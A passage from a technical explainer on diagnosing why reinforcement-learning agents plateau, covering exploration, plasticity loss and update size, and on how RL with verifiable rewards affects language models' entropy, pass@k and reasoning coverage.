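| Good behaviour never sampled | Low | Low | Low | Often low, but high if the agent still acts at random | Start some episodes close to the reward and see whether the agent learns |
| Good behaviour sampled but not learned | Low | Low | High | Low or high | Train a new network on the stored episodes and see whether it does better |
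| Good behaviour learned only on a narrow set of states | High | Low | High, close to the training return | Usually low | Start training episodes from more varied states and see whether the test return rises |
| Network too small or no longer able to learn | Low, or rises and then stalls | Low | Low or high | Low or high | Add fresh parameters to a copy of the network; if nothing changes, retrain with a larger one |
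| Updates too large | Rises, then stalls | Stalls at a similar level | Above the training return | Low or high | Reload the stuck agent and make its updates smaller |

The causes overlap. An agent may fail to learn from its good episodes because its network has lost some of its ability to learn or because its updates are too large. It can also have several problems at once, or one after another.

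A return is low only in comparison with something, such as a human player's score. In a very small environment, a researcher can calculate the best possible return exactly and compare against that. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) describes a classroom exercise in which students raise the reward for falling into a pit to +5. The agent then ended up in a pit with all ten random seeds, which made the reward look badly chosen. But the calculated optimal policy went to the goal for a return of 6.38, while a pit gave a return of only about 4.0. The agent had converged prematurely because the pit was closer to the start and ended the episode, so it rarely learned what lay beyond. If the optimal policy had also gone to the pit, the reward would have been at fault.

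### Comparing an agent with its own best episodes

In larger environments nobody knows the best possible return, but the agent's best past episodes can serve as a substitute. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, compares the average return of a policy with the average return of the best 5% of episodes the agent has generated. If the best episodes are much better than the policy's average, the agent has found good behaviour but failed to adopt it. If the two are about the same and the return is poor, the agent has probably not found anything better to learn from.

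To compare games with different scoring, Berseth scales the difference:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{policy}}}{V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{initial}}}$$

Here $V_{\text{best}}$ is the average return of the best 5% of episodes, $V_{\text{policy}}$ is the average return of the learned policy, and $V_{\text{initial}}$ is the policy's average return before training. A gap of 0 means the policy matches its best episodes, and a gap of 1 means it is no better than before training.

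Berseth trained PPO and DQN agents on a range of tasks, using four random seeds for each. On five Atari games chosen to represent the whole collection, the gap was about 0.68, meaning the policies had covered only about a third of the distance from their starting level to their best episodes. In the harder environments, the best experience was typically two to three times as good as the policy's performance. There was almost no gap on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that standard algorithms handle well.

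Berseth calculates the best 5% both over all of training and over recent episodes only, which helps separate two kinds of failure. If only the all-time figure is high, the agent once behaved well but later stopped, as in coverage collapse. If the recent figure is also high, the agent keeps producing good episodes but fails to learn from them. On the five Atari games, the two figures were similar.

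Berseth concludes that difficulty in learning from experience often holds these algorithms back more than exploration does. Two further experiments support this. Adding an RND novelty bonus raised the returns of both algorithms but also widened the gap. On two Atari games, a much deeper network had a larger gap than the usual one with three convolutional layers.

Part of the gap comes from luck, however. A gambler who always plays the best machine, which pays one coin on 40% of pulls, averages 0.4 coins per pull. The best 5% of those pulls all pay one coin, 2.5 times the average, though the gambler has nothing left to learn. Berseth acknowledges that the measure can overestimate the problem and repeats the comparison in fully deterministic games, where replaying the best recorded sequence of actions gives the same score again. The policies still fell short of that score.

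The randomness an agent uses to explore can also cause part of the gap. In a simplified version of Breakout, DQN's random actions kept moving it off good paths. When Berseth removed them, the policy came close to its best 5%. But removing the randomness made the policy worse in HalfCheetah and for PPO on Montezuma's Revenge. The wider gap with an RND bonus may have a similar explanation, because the bonus rewards the agent for things other than scoring.

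A large gap between an agent's average return and its best episodes also doesn't rule out an exploration failure. On Montezuma's Revenge, DQN's average return stayed near zero while its best 5% of episodes scored much more. DQN failed to learn from those successes, but it may also have explored too little, because its best episodes include only what it has found, and the game has many rooms that a weak agent never enters.

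The best episodes may also come from a policy that later training made worse. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that performance can vary considerably during training, and that both the final policy and the best of those tested at regular intervals can perform much worse than the best policy the agent had along the way. It recommends using a separate validation stage to choose among saved policies. If an old checkpoint scores far better than the final one, the agent learned the behaviour and then lost it.

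### Early overfitting that looks like underfitting

An agent can fail to learn from good data because it first overfit bad data. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer et al., 2022) defines primacy bias as a tendency to overfit initial experiences in a way that harms later learning. The agent's earliest data comes from a near-random policy, so it contains few examples of good behaviour. A network that fits this data too closely adapts poorly to later data, and the agent then collects worse data than it otherwise would.

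In one experiment, SAC was trained to make a simulated four-legged robot run. SAC normally makes one update per environment step, but here it collected 100 data points, made 100,000 updates on them, and then continued as usual. After almost a million further steps, it had still not recovered.

No one would train an agent like that in practice, so they also tried a milder version, with nine updates per step throughout. This agent performed poorly too. They then gave all of its stored experience to a new agent with the same settings but a freshly initialised network. The new agent improved quickly and approached the best performance on the task.

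This experiment separates the effects of data and learning more cleanly than any comparison of scores. The network architecture, algorithm and data were the same, so neither a network that was too small nor poor exploration caused the failure. The old network had become unable to learn from the data it had. Its training and test returns would both be low, as in underfitting, although the cause was overfitting to a small set of early examples.

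Their remedy is to reinitialise part or all of the network periodically while keeping the stored experience. For SAC on a set of control tasks, resets every 200,000 steps raised the average of the middle half of scores from 501 to 656, though the uncertainty ranges overlap slightly. A similar agent that learns from images improved from 569 to 762. Resets did not help much on tasks where the agent was already succeeding. Deleting the stored experience at each reset greatly hurt performance, which confirms that the old data was worth keeping.

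*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) cites work from 2024 that attributes primacy bias to diverging value estimates instead of overfitting. Early data covers few actions, so the network has to estimate the values of the rest without data. Because its training targets include its own estimates, errors can compound until the values diverge. On this account, limited early coverage makes primacy bias partly an exploration problem. Recording the largest value estimate during training can help to tell the two explanations apart, since overfitting alone does not make values diverge.

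### Networks that stop learning

Researchers call the general form of this problem loss of plasticity, where plasticity is a network's ability to learn from new data. It can happen without any exploration. Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, saved an agent's policy every 10 million frames while it learned an Atari game. They assembled a set of game states and their values for each saved policy, then trained one network to predict the values in each set in turn. The network took longer and longer to fit each new set, while a network restarted from scratch for each set did not slow down.

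In a complete agent, plasticity is harder to isolate because the agent's behaviour determines its data. If a reset helps, the reason may be that the new network acts differently and finds new things. Plasticity injection avoids this at the moment of the change. The researcher freezes the final layers of the network, $h_\theta$, and adds two identical copies of a new, randomly initialised set of layers. Only one of the copies keeps learning:

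$$\underbrace{h_{\theta}(x)}_{\text{frozen}} + \underbrace{h_{\theta'_1}(x)}_{\text{learning}} - \underbrace{h_{\theta'_2}(x)}_{\text{frozen}}$$

The two copies cancel out at first, so the agent's predictions do not change. The number of trainable parameters also stays the same. If the agent then escapes its plateau, its old layers had probably lost their ability to learn.

Nikishin and colleagues tried this with a Double DQN agent on 57 Atari games, using three random seeds. The agent had stopped improving in both Phoenix and Assault. The injection doubled its final return in Phoenix but made no difference in Assault. They found that at a score of about 2,800, Assault enters a new phase that requires a previously irrelevant action. The plateau in Phoenix therefore came from the network and the one in Assault from exploration, although the two learning curves look alike.

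Trying the injection at different times can also show when loss of plasticity starts to affect learning. In Phoenix, the agent seemed to have lost its plasticity by about 25 million frames. In Space Invaders, the agent kept improving, but an injection made it learn faster late in training. Its loss of plasticity seemed to have an effect only after about 100 million frames. This is the researchers' best interpretation, since plasticity has no agreed definition that would allow a direct check.

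Bordne and Biedenkapp use a more direct measurement, which builds on earlier work. They take a copy of the network and ask it to learn its own current predictions plus a random offset for each input. If $L$ is the error before training and $L'$ the error after a fixed number of updates, plasticity is

$$\mathcal{P} = \frac{L - L'}{L}$$

The offset is the sine of a random angle, whose square averages one half, so the starting error is always about 0.5. A network that reduces it to 0.05 has a plasticity of 0.9, and one that only reaches 0.45 has a plasticity of 0.1. The measurement needs no extra episodes. A low value is a reason to try an injection or a reset, but it does not prove that plasticity limits the agent's return.

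Bordne and Biedenkapp used this measure in October 2026 to study SAC on three control tasks with random noise added to the agent's observations or actions. In principle, the noise should average out over a long run, but if early data has a lasting influence on the network, so does the noise in it. Resets and other methods that preserve plasticity improved results on the two harder tasks but not on the easiest, and with noisy observations the advantage of resets grew as the noise increased. Plasticity fell most early in training. In the hardest settings, diverging value estimates did more damage than a gradual loss of plasticity. On easier tasks, noise sometimes helped the network stay adaptable. The experiments used five seeds and did not directly test whether early noise has a lasting effect on the network.

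A larger network is the obvious remedy for underfitting, but it can make this kind of failure worse. In *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained networks of different sizes to classify images. All of them fitted the data well while the labels stayed fixed. When the labels changed from time to time, only the shallower networks recovered, and only partly. On two Atari games, the deeper networks' returns collapsed, their gradients faded and more of their neurons became almost inactive. Adding connections that skip layers and changing the optimiser improved the results in 90% of 57 games. So if retraining with a larger network does not help, the smaller network may still have been too small. The test is more informative if the larger network is designed to stay trainable.

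Symptoms of lost plasticity do not all have the same cause. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) studies PPO agents that choose actions from a bell curve, as is usual when actions are continuous quantities such as motor force. The curve's width, $\sigma$, determines how much the agent explores. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, as the curve narrows, the gradient grows at least in proportion to $1/\sigma$ and the sharpness of the objective at least in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$. If $\sigma$ falls from 0.5 to 0.05, these lower bounds rise by factors of 10 and 100. A sharper objective needs smaller steps, so a learning rate that was safe may become far too high.

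These agents had exploding gradients, whereas those of Creus Castanyer and colleagues had vanishing ones, so a change in gradient size alone does not identify the cause. Grieco and colleagues also suggest that several known remedies for lost plasticity work partly because they affect $\sigma$. If so, too little exploration can cause what look like network problems, and adding fresh parameters would not fix the cause. Keeping $\sigma$ large in a copy of the agent would test this.

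Researchers still have no agreed theory of what causes plasticity loss. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, lists measurable symptoms such as inactive neurons and growing parameters, but reports that nobody can predict which environments will trigger a severe case. It recommends starting with general methods such as layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network on a steady scale. In Bordne and Biedenkapp's tests with noisy observations, however, resets alone beat resets combined with layer normalisation at every noise level. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) proposes two separate mechanisms, one of which is a weakening of the gradient, and offers a remedy for that weakening.

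### Updates that are too large

Even when a network can still learn and its data is good, it may get stuck if each update changes the policy too much. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) show that this happens to PPO in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*. PPO collects a batch of experience, adjusts the policy on it many times, and then collects a new batch. Because the batch is only a sample, improving the policy's score on it does not necessarily improve the policy's true return. If the policy changes a lot on each batch, it keeps overshooting.

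They compare this to ordinary gradient descent with noise, and use a simple example in which the task is to find the lowest point of the function $x^\top x$ in 50 dimensions. The random error added to each gradient has a typical length of 3. The distance from the minimum at which the search ends up depends on the step size:

| Step size | Typical final distance from the minimum | Reduction in distance per step, without noise |
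|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 2% |

A search with large steps gets close to the minimum quickly but then jumps around it forever, while one with small steps gets closer but takes much longer. Once a search is jumping around, more steps of the same size do not help, so the plateau can look permanent.

PPO limits how far the policy can move from a reference policy, and the strength of this limit acts as the step size. Beukman and colleagues tested this idea on a walking task with 512 different robot bodies. Agents with a weak limit stopped improving at a low success rate. When the researchers reloaded these agents and strengthened the limit, learning resumed at once, and the agents eventually did as well as those trained with the stronger limit from the beginning. Weakening the limit in a good agent lowered its success rate to the level where the weak-limit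 agents had stopped improving.

Since the stuck agents recovered with their existing networks, lost plasticity cannot explain the plateau. The task also gives frequent rewards, so a hard-to-find reward is an unlikely cause. Adjusting the learning rate, the usual first response, could not make up for a limit that was too weak.

A useful sign of this problem is a policy that keeps changing while its return stays flat. Nguyen and colleagues counted the states in which an agent's preferred action changed from one evaluation to the next. They treat many changes as a sign of active exploration and few as a sign of convergence or stagnation. But Beukman and colleagues' stuck agents had large policy changes and large gradients, so many changes can also mean that the agent is going back and forth. Many changes indicate successful exploration only if the return also rises.

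The other remedy is to make each update more reliable by collecting more data for it. Beukman and colleagues combine the two remedies in one ratio, the amount of data divided by the KL divergence between the policies before and after the update. A million steps of experience with a divergence of 0.02 give a ratio of 50 million, and four million steps with a divergence of 0.01 give 400 million. Agents with a low ratio reached a plateau early, while those with a very high ratio learned too slowly to finish. The best ratio rose with the length of training.

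Running more copies of the environment in parallel raises this ratio. On Kinetix, a large family of two-dimensional physics puzzles, the standard set-up stopped improving before 10 billion steps and later got worse. With more than a million parallel environments, 512 times as many as in the standard set-up, performance kept improving up to a trillion steps. The reloading experiment isolates the effect of update size more cleanly, because nearly every parallel environment in Kinetix contains a different puzzle, so adding environments also makes the data more varied. Beukman and colleagues limit their explanation to tasks with frequent rewards. When rewards are rare, a million episodes may all fail, and the update is then more reliable but still based only on failures.

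### Random play as a baseline, and the limits of entropy

Before looking for the cause of a low score, it helps to know what an agent would score by acting at random. Keshari measured this for eight Procgen games, using the same levels the trained agents played. Random play averages 3.15 in Heist and 0.09 in Bossfight, so a score of 3 is no better than chance in Heist but well above it in Bossfight.

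Comparing scores with random play changes how some generalisation gaps look. After 25 million steps on Heist, the agents scored 6.94 on training levels and 3.00 on new ones. Random play would score about as much on the new levels, so there is no evidence that anything the agents learned transferred, even though they kept 43% of their training score. The Miner agents from the previous section scored about five times as much as random play when they sampled their actions, but less than random play when they always took the most probable one. Someone who tested them only the second way might conclude that they had learned nothing and look for an exploration failure.

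Random play is a weak baseline. In Dodgeball, the agents scored 1.09, clearly above the 0.47 for random button presses, but no better than an agent that Cobbe and colleagues had trained without letting it see the screen.

Keshari also tested whether policy entropy is a reliable sign of failure. The maximum entropy for 15 actions is $\ln 15 \approx 2.71$, and he counted a policy as not yet settled if its entropy was above 2.0. This cut-off flagged six of the eight games. Agents were clearly better than random play on new levels in four of those six, but not in the other two. Bigfish fell below the cut-off, but its score was not clearly above chance.

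Much of the entropy did not reflect indecision, because many of Procgen's 15 buttons do the same thing. If an agent is certain it should go left but divides its choices evenly between three buttons that all move it left, its entropy is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, or 41% of the maximum, although its behaviour is completely predictable. Keshari found that between 32% and 66% of the measured entropy, depending on the game, came from such equivalent actions. Adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before calculating the entropy removes some of this error.

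The study is small. Keshari, working alone, trained PPO agents on half of the Procgen games, with six runs per game, for 8 million steps instead of the usual 25 million. The agents were therefore weaker than those in most published work, and Keshari chose the entropy cut-offs himself. The three games with longer runs also had 16 times as many parallel environments, which can itself affect whether PPO gets stuck. The warnings about baselines and equivalent buttons do not depend on the study's scale, but the number of games affected may.

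Raising the entropy to see whether performance improves is also an uncertain test. Nguyen and colleagues' agents stayed stuck on the cheapest action even when they made more random choices, because random choices explored their problem poorly. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) shows that increasing entropy can also make learning from stored data less accurate. If the return rises, exploration was probably part of the problem, but if it doesn't, the agent may still need a better kind of exploration.

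Hussing and colleagues also stress that separate runs of the same algorithm can produce very different policies, even when their returns are similar. An improvement after an intervention in a single run may be chance, so a researcher should run both the changed and the unchanged version with several seeds.

### A worked example

A fictional team trains a robot to fetch parcels in simulated warehouses. A return of 100 means the robot fetched every parcel in time. After 10 million steps of PPO, its training return has plateaued at 31, and the robot scores 29 in warehouses it has not seen. It has six actions, and its policy entropy is 0.35, out of a maximum of 1.79.

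Both returns are low, as in underfitting, and the low entropy suggests that the robot settled on a poor habit too early. The team is tempted to raise the entropy bonus and start again. Instead, it first collects some more numbers:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 8 |
| Person controlling the robot | 97 |
| Best 5% of all training episodes | 84 |
| Best 5% of the last million steps | 80 |
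| Current policy in the warehouses where the best episodes took place | 36 |

The robot scores well above random play, and the small difference between its training and test returns rules out a narrow habit that fails elsewhere. Its best episodes score far above its average, a gap of (84 − 31) / (84 − 8) ≈ 0.70 on Berseth's scale. Luck explains little of this gap, because the current policy scores only 5 points more than usual in the warehouses that produced those episodes, and the simulator has no other randomness. The robot is therefore still exploring enough to produce good episodes, but it is failing to learn from them.

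The team now makes four copies of the robot's current state, changes one thing in each of three, and trains every version for another 2 million steps with three seeds:

| Change | Returns | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30, 31, 33 | 31 |
| Larger entropy bonus | 27, 31, 32 | 30 |
| Fresh parameters added to the network | 30, 32, 35 | 32 |
| Tighter limit on each update | 55, 58, 61 | 58 |

Only the tighter limit on update size made a difference larger than the variation between seeds, so the updates were too large. Adding parameters hardly helped, which makes lost plasticity an unlikely cause.

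The team keeps the tighter limit and continues training. The return rises to 78 and stalls again. The best 5% of recent episodes now average 85, so the gap has shrunk to (85 − 78) / (85 − 8) ≈ 0.09, but a person still scores 97. Recordings show that people use the goods lift to reach parcels on the upper floor, while the robot has not taken the lift in the last million steps. The ride takes 40 steps, and a robot that leaves early gets no reward.

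This plateau fits the pattern seen when an agent never samples a behaviour it needs. The team tests this by starting one episode in ten with the robot already on the upper floor, then halfway up in the lift, and finally at the lift door. After 3 million more steps, the robot uses the lift in ordinary episodes and scores 93 in training and 91 in new warehouses.

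## What happens when language models are trained by reinforcement learning?

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers first pretrain it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This base model can solve some mathematics problems and write some working programs. Reinforcement learning then trains it to succeed more often. Because it starts with a competent policy, it doesn't have to find good behaviour from nothing, unlike an agent that begins a video game by pressing random buttons. But it may never solve the hardest problems, and it may stop using methods it already knew.

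### Learning from a checker

The usual method for reasoning tasks is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several answers to a problem, and a program checks each one, for example by comparing the final number with the known solution or by running tests on code. Training then makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes this training as a Markov decision process. The state is the problem plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the model receives a reward for the outcome only after the last token. An answer of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about $10^{94}$ possible forms, so a model that chose tokens at random would practically never earn a reward. Pretraining concentrates probability on sensible text,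 including some correct solutions, so the model can find some rewarded answers early in training. As in other policy-gradient training, the model explores only to the extent that its samples differ from one another.

Many experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that compares each answer with the others to the same problem. If the model writes $G$ answers with rewards $r^1, \dots, r^G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

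$$A^i = \frac{r^i - \text{mean}(r^1,\dots,r^G)}{\text{std}(r^1,\dots,r^G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. If one answer out of 16 is correct, it has an advantage of 3.9 and each wrong one has −0.26. If eight are correct, the advantages are 1 and −1. If all 16 are wrong, there is no difference between the rewards, and the algorithm sets every advantage to zero. The model then learns nothing from the problem.

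Like the diver who never reaches the chest, a model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from, and its low score looks like underfitting. *POPE* (2026) describes how this failure reinforces itself, as the model gets better at problems it sometimes solves and stops learning from those it never solves. Neither larger batches nor longer training helps. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding only the final answer produced no progress on extremely hard mathematics problems, while rewarding partial progress, measured against one reference solution per problem, led to improvement.

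If the model has solved a problem before, stored answers can restore the learning signal. *R3* (Jiang, Zhao et al., 2026) adds an earlier correct answer to a group that is entirely wrong, and an earlier wrong answer to a group that is entirely correct. For problems with persistently low scores, the method shows the model one of its past mistakes and prompts it to reconsider.

### Why the model's answers become more alike

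Training can also make the model's answers less varied when several kinds of answer are equally good. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly by algebra in 30% of its answers and by geometry in 5%, and is wrong in the other 65%. Both methods earn the same reward, but the policy gradient is proportional to how often the model uses each one, so the score for algebra initially rises six times as fast. Treating the three kinds of answer as arms of a softmax bandit, and training in small steps until 99% of answers are correct, gives:

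| Kind of answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, by algebra | 30% | 97.6% |
| Correct, by geometry | 5% | 1.4% |
| Wrong | 65% | 1.0% |
| Entropy | 0.79 | 0.13 |

The model has improved on this problem, but if its tendency to use algebra carries over to a problem that only geometry can solve, it will do worse there. Each new batch also contains fewer geometric answers, so training has fewer chances to reinforce geometry. Researchers call a rapid loss of variety in a model's answers entropy collapse.

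Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derived a general version of this effect, in which the change in entropy depends on the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage. Rewarding an already likely token lowers the entropy, while rewarding a rare one raises it. In their experiments the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, which explains why entropy kept falling.

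They trained eleven models from four families with three algorithms and no KL penalty. According to a June 2025 summary of the paper, entropy had fallen by 73% after 200 gradient steps, about a twelfth of the training run. By then the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. The relationship between performance $R$ and entropy $H$ fitted the equation

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. When the entropy reaches zero, performance can rise no further than $b - a$.

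The equation and the percentages are consistent. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) measured an entropy of 0.3657 for one model before training. If a model starts at that entropy and loses 73% of it, the equation gives 76% of the total possible gain.

Cui and colleagues conclude that models gain performance by losing entropy and that the performance ceiling is predictable. The equation alone can't show that the loss of entropy causes the gain, because training could be changing both. It also describes only runs that do nothing to keep entropy up. When the researchers did keep it up, the models performed better, so the ceiling depends on the training method and is not a fixed limit of the model.

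Entropy can collapse much faster in small projects. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, documents runs on one or a few graphics processors, including a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30. In some later versions of the agent, entropy exploded instead. In one run, the reward rose for 1,302 steps even though accuracy was falling.

### Pass@k

A score based on a single attempt can't reveal this loss of variety. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, averaged over a set of problems. If each answer to a problem is correct with probability $p$,

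$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. After training, it has a 90% chance on seven of them and no chance on the other three.

| Attempts ($k$) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 63% |
| 4 | 34% | 70% |
| 16 | 81% | 70% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 70% |

The trained model does much better than the base model with one attempt, but it gains almost nothing after the first few, and the base model overtakes it at the twelfth. Pass@1 therefore measures reliability, while pass@k at large $k$ measures coverage.

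Coverage matters when a user can check many answers quickly, as with computer programs and formal proofs. One way to get more varied answers is to raise the temperature, which makes the probabilities of possible next tokens more even. Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues (2026) found in *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* that this reliably improved the chance of success over several attempts for earlier models, but often not for recent ones trained heavily with reinforcement learning. A higher temperature made results worse for the thinking version of one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

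They also found that the network's middle layers still spread probability over several tokens when the final layer put nearly all of it on one. Using the middle layers to choose some tokens raised the average score by 0.61 percentage points with one attempt and 1.03 with sixteen, without further training. Some of the lost variety may therefore still be inside the model, although these gains are small.

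### Does training find new solutions?

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems the base model could already solve. They call the second possibility sharpening.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for sharpening in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using several model families and trained models released by other groups. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, rose to the tens or hundreds. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at $k$ = 128. In a separate training run,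 pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

A model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right number without a valid argument, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions that each model had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one valid argument for 24 of its 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. The results were similar in programming, where guessing is nearly impossible because an answer has to pass a set of tests.

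Low entropy explained only part of the gap. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, but it still solved fewer problems over many attempts. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. They also tested an existing small model trained to copy the answers of a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1, and its pass@k was consistently well above the base model's.

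Later experiments found similar sharpening on tasks where the base model was already fairly strong. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) selected 29 GSM8K problems that a model got wrong before RLVR, when it always chose the most probable token, and right afterwards. With 64 random samples per problem, the base model solved all 29. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found a similar pattern in factual recall, where the trained models led up to $k$ = 64 samples, but the gap had narrowed substantially by $k$ = 256.

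A model can also lose solutions it had before. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds this loss on problems that the base model solves only occasionally. The base model has little coverage to lose on problems it never solves.

The loss does not always occur. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, trained two Qwen3 base models with GRPO and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. The smaller model's pass@32 fell on one set, rose on three and stayed the same on two. The larger model's fell on four, rose on one and stayed the same on one. The smaller model's fall, from 43.3% to 33.3%, was on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition with only 30 problems, so it represents three problems.

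### The case for new abilities

A language model gives every possible text a probability above zero, so a base model could in principle solve any problem with enough attempts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* therefore considers which problems a model can solve with a large but finite amount of computing. Its training method, MaxRL, gives more weight to problems the model rarely solves. On the 2025 AIME, the MaxRL model solved every problem that either the base model or a GRPO model solved, and three more. The other two models assigned very low probabilities to its correct answers to those three.

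The effect of training seems to depend on how difficult the problems are. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) grouped training problems by how many of eight answers were correct. Training only on the group with no correct answers raised pass@256 above the base model's, while training on groups with more correct answers could lower it. Ordinary training therefore combines updates that can expand coverage with others that mostly sharpen the policy, and their combined effect may hide the expansion.

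The paper also found that some problems the base model had failed in every attempt became solvable during training. This is weaker evidence, because a model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt still has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts. The paper analyzes this kind of sampling noise.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the earlier stages of training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), models that had first learned from worked solutions to the same questions mostly sharpened under reinforcement learning. When reinforcement learning began directly from a pretraining checkpoint, both pass@1 and pass@32 improved. The paper suggests that the worked solutions had left the models with little to discover.

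*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found in a controlled setting that reinforcement learning raised pass@128 above the base model's only if pretraining had not covered the task heavily and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. On familiar tasks, the base model needed only more attempts to succeed. On tasks that were too hard, the model succeeded too rarely for training to improve it.

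### Learning to combine skills

New abilities may come from combining old ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model a set of functions that transform strings of characters. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on combinations of two functions, where the output of the first is the input to the second. The model could then handle combinations it had not seen, including some with more than two functions. Ordinary next-token training on the same data did not achieve this.

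In a blog post about the work, Yuan and colleagues respond to the pass@k evidence by arguing that the apparent lack of new skills is limited to tasks where the base model already has a decent pass@k. They also found that a model trained by reinforcement learning on the separate functions became good at each one but could not combine them.

That result helps to explain why another study found so little progress. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on individual mathematical skills, and they often scored above 69% on each skill. They usually failed when a problem required two skills together. But training on combined problems does carry over to longer combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained some models on single problems and others on pairs in which the second problem needs the answer to the first. The table shows their accuracy on chains of three problems:

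| Model size (parameters) | Trained on single problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks in turn improves the individual skills. It recommends training on whole tasks with several steps and a checkable result.

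It is less clear whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills if it has never done so before. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen some two-part problems during earlier supervised training learned to solve problems with three to five parts. A model without those examples did not improve, although it had all the individual skills. This conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' findings. One possible reason is that a model that almost never combines skills successfully by chance gets almost no reward to learn from. The result would then depend on how rare that first success is.

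Experiments with ordinary language models leave open whether a solution was already in the pretraining data. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* avoids this problem by using an artificial system of rules for rewriting symbols, so the pretraining data is fully known. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved, even with many more attempts.

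Longer training may also produce new abilities. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* restarted training from an apparent plateau and continued for 2,000 steps. Accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when the scoring ignored answer formatting. The paper calls this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), other work has also found that longer, carefully controlled training can expand the range of problems a model can solve.

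By late 2026, there was evidence that reinforcement learning sharpens a model's existing abilities under some conditions and creates new ones under others. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) found that RLVR changed a model's final output probabilities but did not reshape its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (August 2026), a survey, attributes many of the conflicting findings to how well the base model already suits the task. This explanation seems the most plausible. Sharpening is common on familiar problems, and new abilities are more likely if training includes unfamiliar tasks that the model can occasionally solve. Most of this evidence comes from small models and mathematics problems, so it may not apply to the largest training runs.

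### Keeping entropy up

The most direct remedies for entropy collapse keep entropy from falling, either by adjusting the entropy bonus during training so that entropy stays above a threshold or by changing the update itself. PPO and GRPO stop rewarding an increase in a token's probability once the probability exceeds a set multiple of its old value, usually 1.2, so there is little reward for raising a 1% probability above 1.2% in one update. Clip-Higher, part of the DAPO training recipe, raises this limit, for example to 1.28, so that rare but successful tokens can become common faster. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* (2025) shows that the clipping limits themselves push entropy up or down, and that tuning them can prevent collapse.

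Cui and colleagues targeted the few tokens with the highest covariance between log-probability and advantage, since these drive the loss of entropy. Clip-Cov ignores the gradient from those tokens, and KL-Cov penalises changes in their probabilities. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in the documentation of a training library, gives the average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
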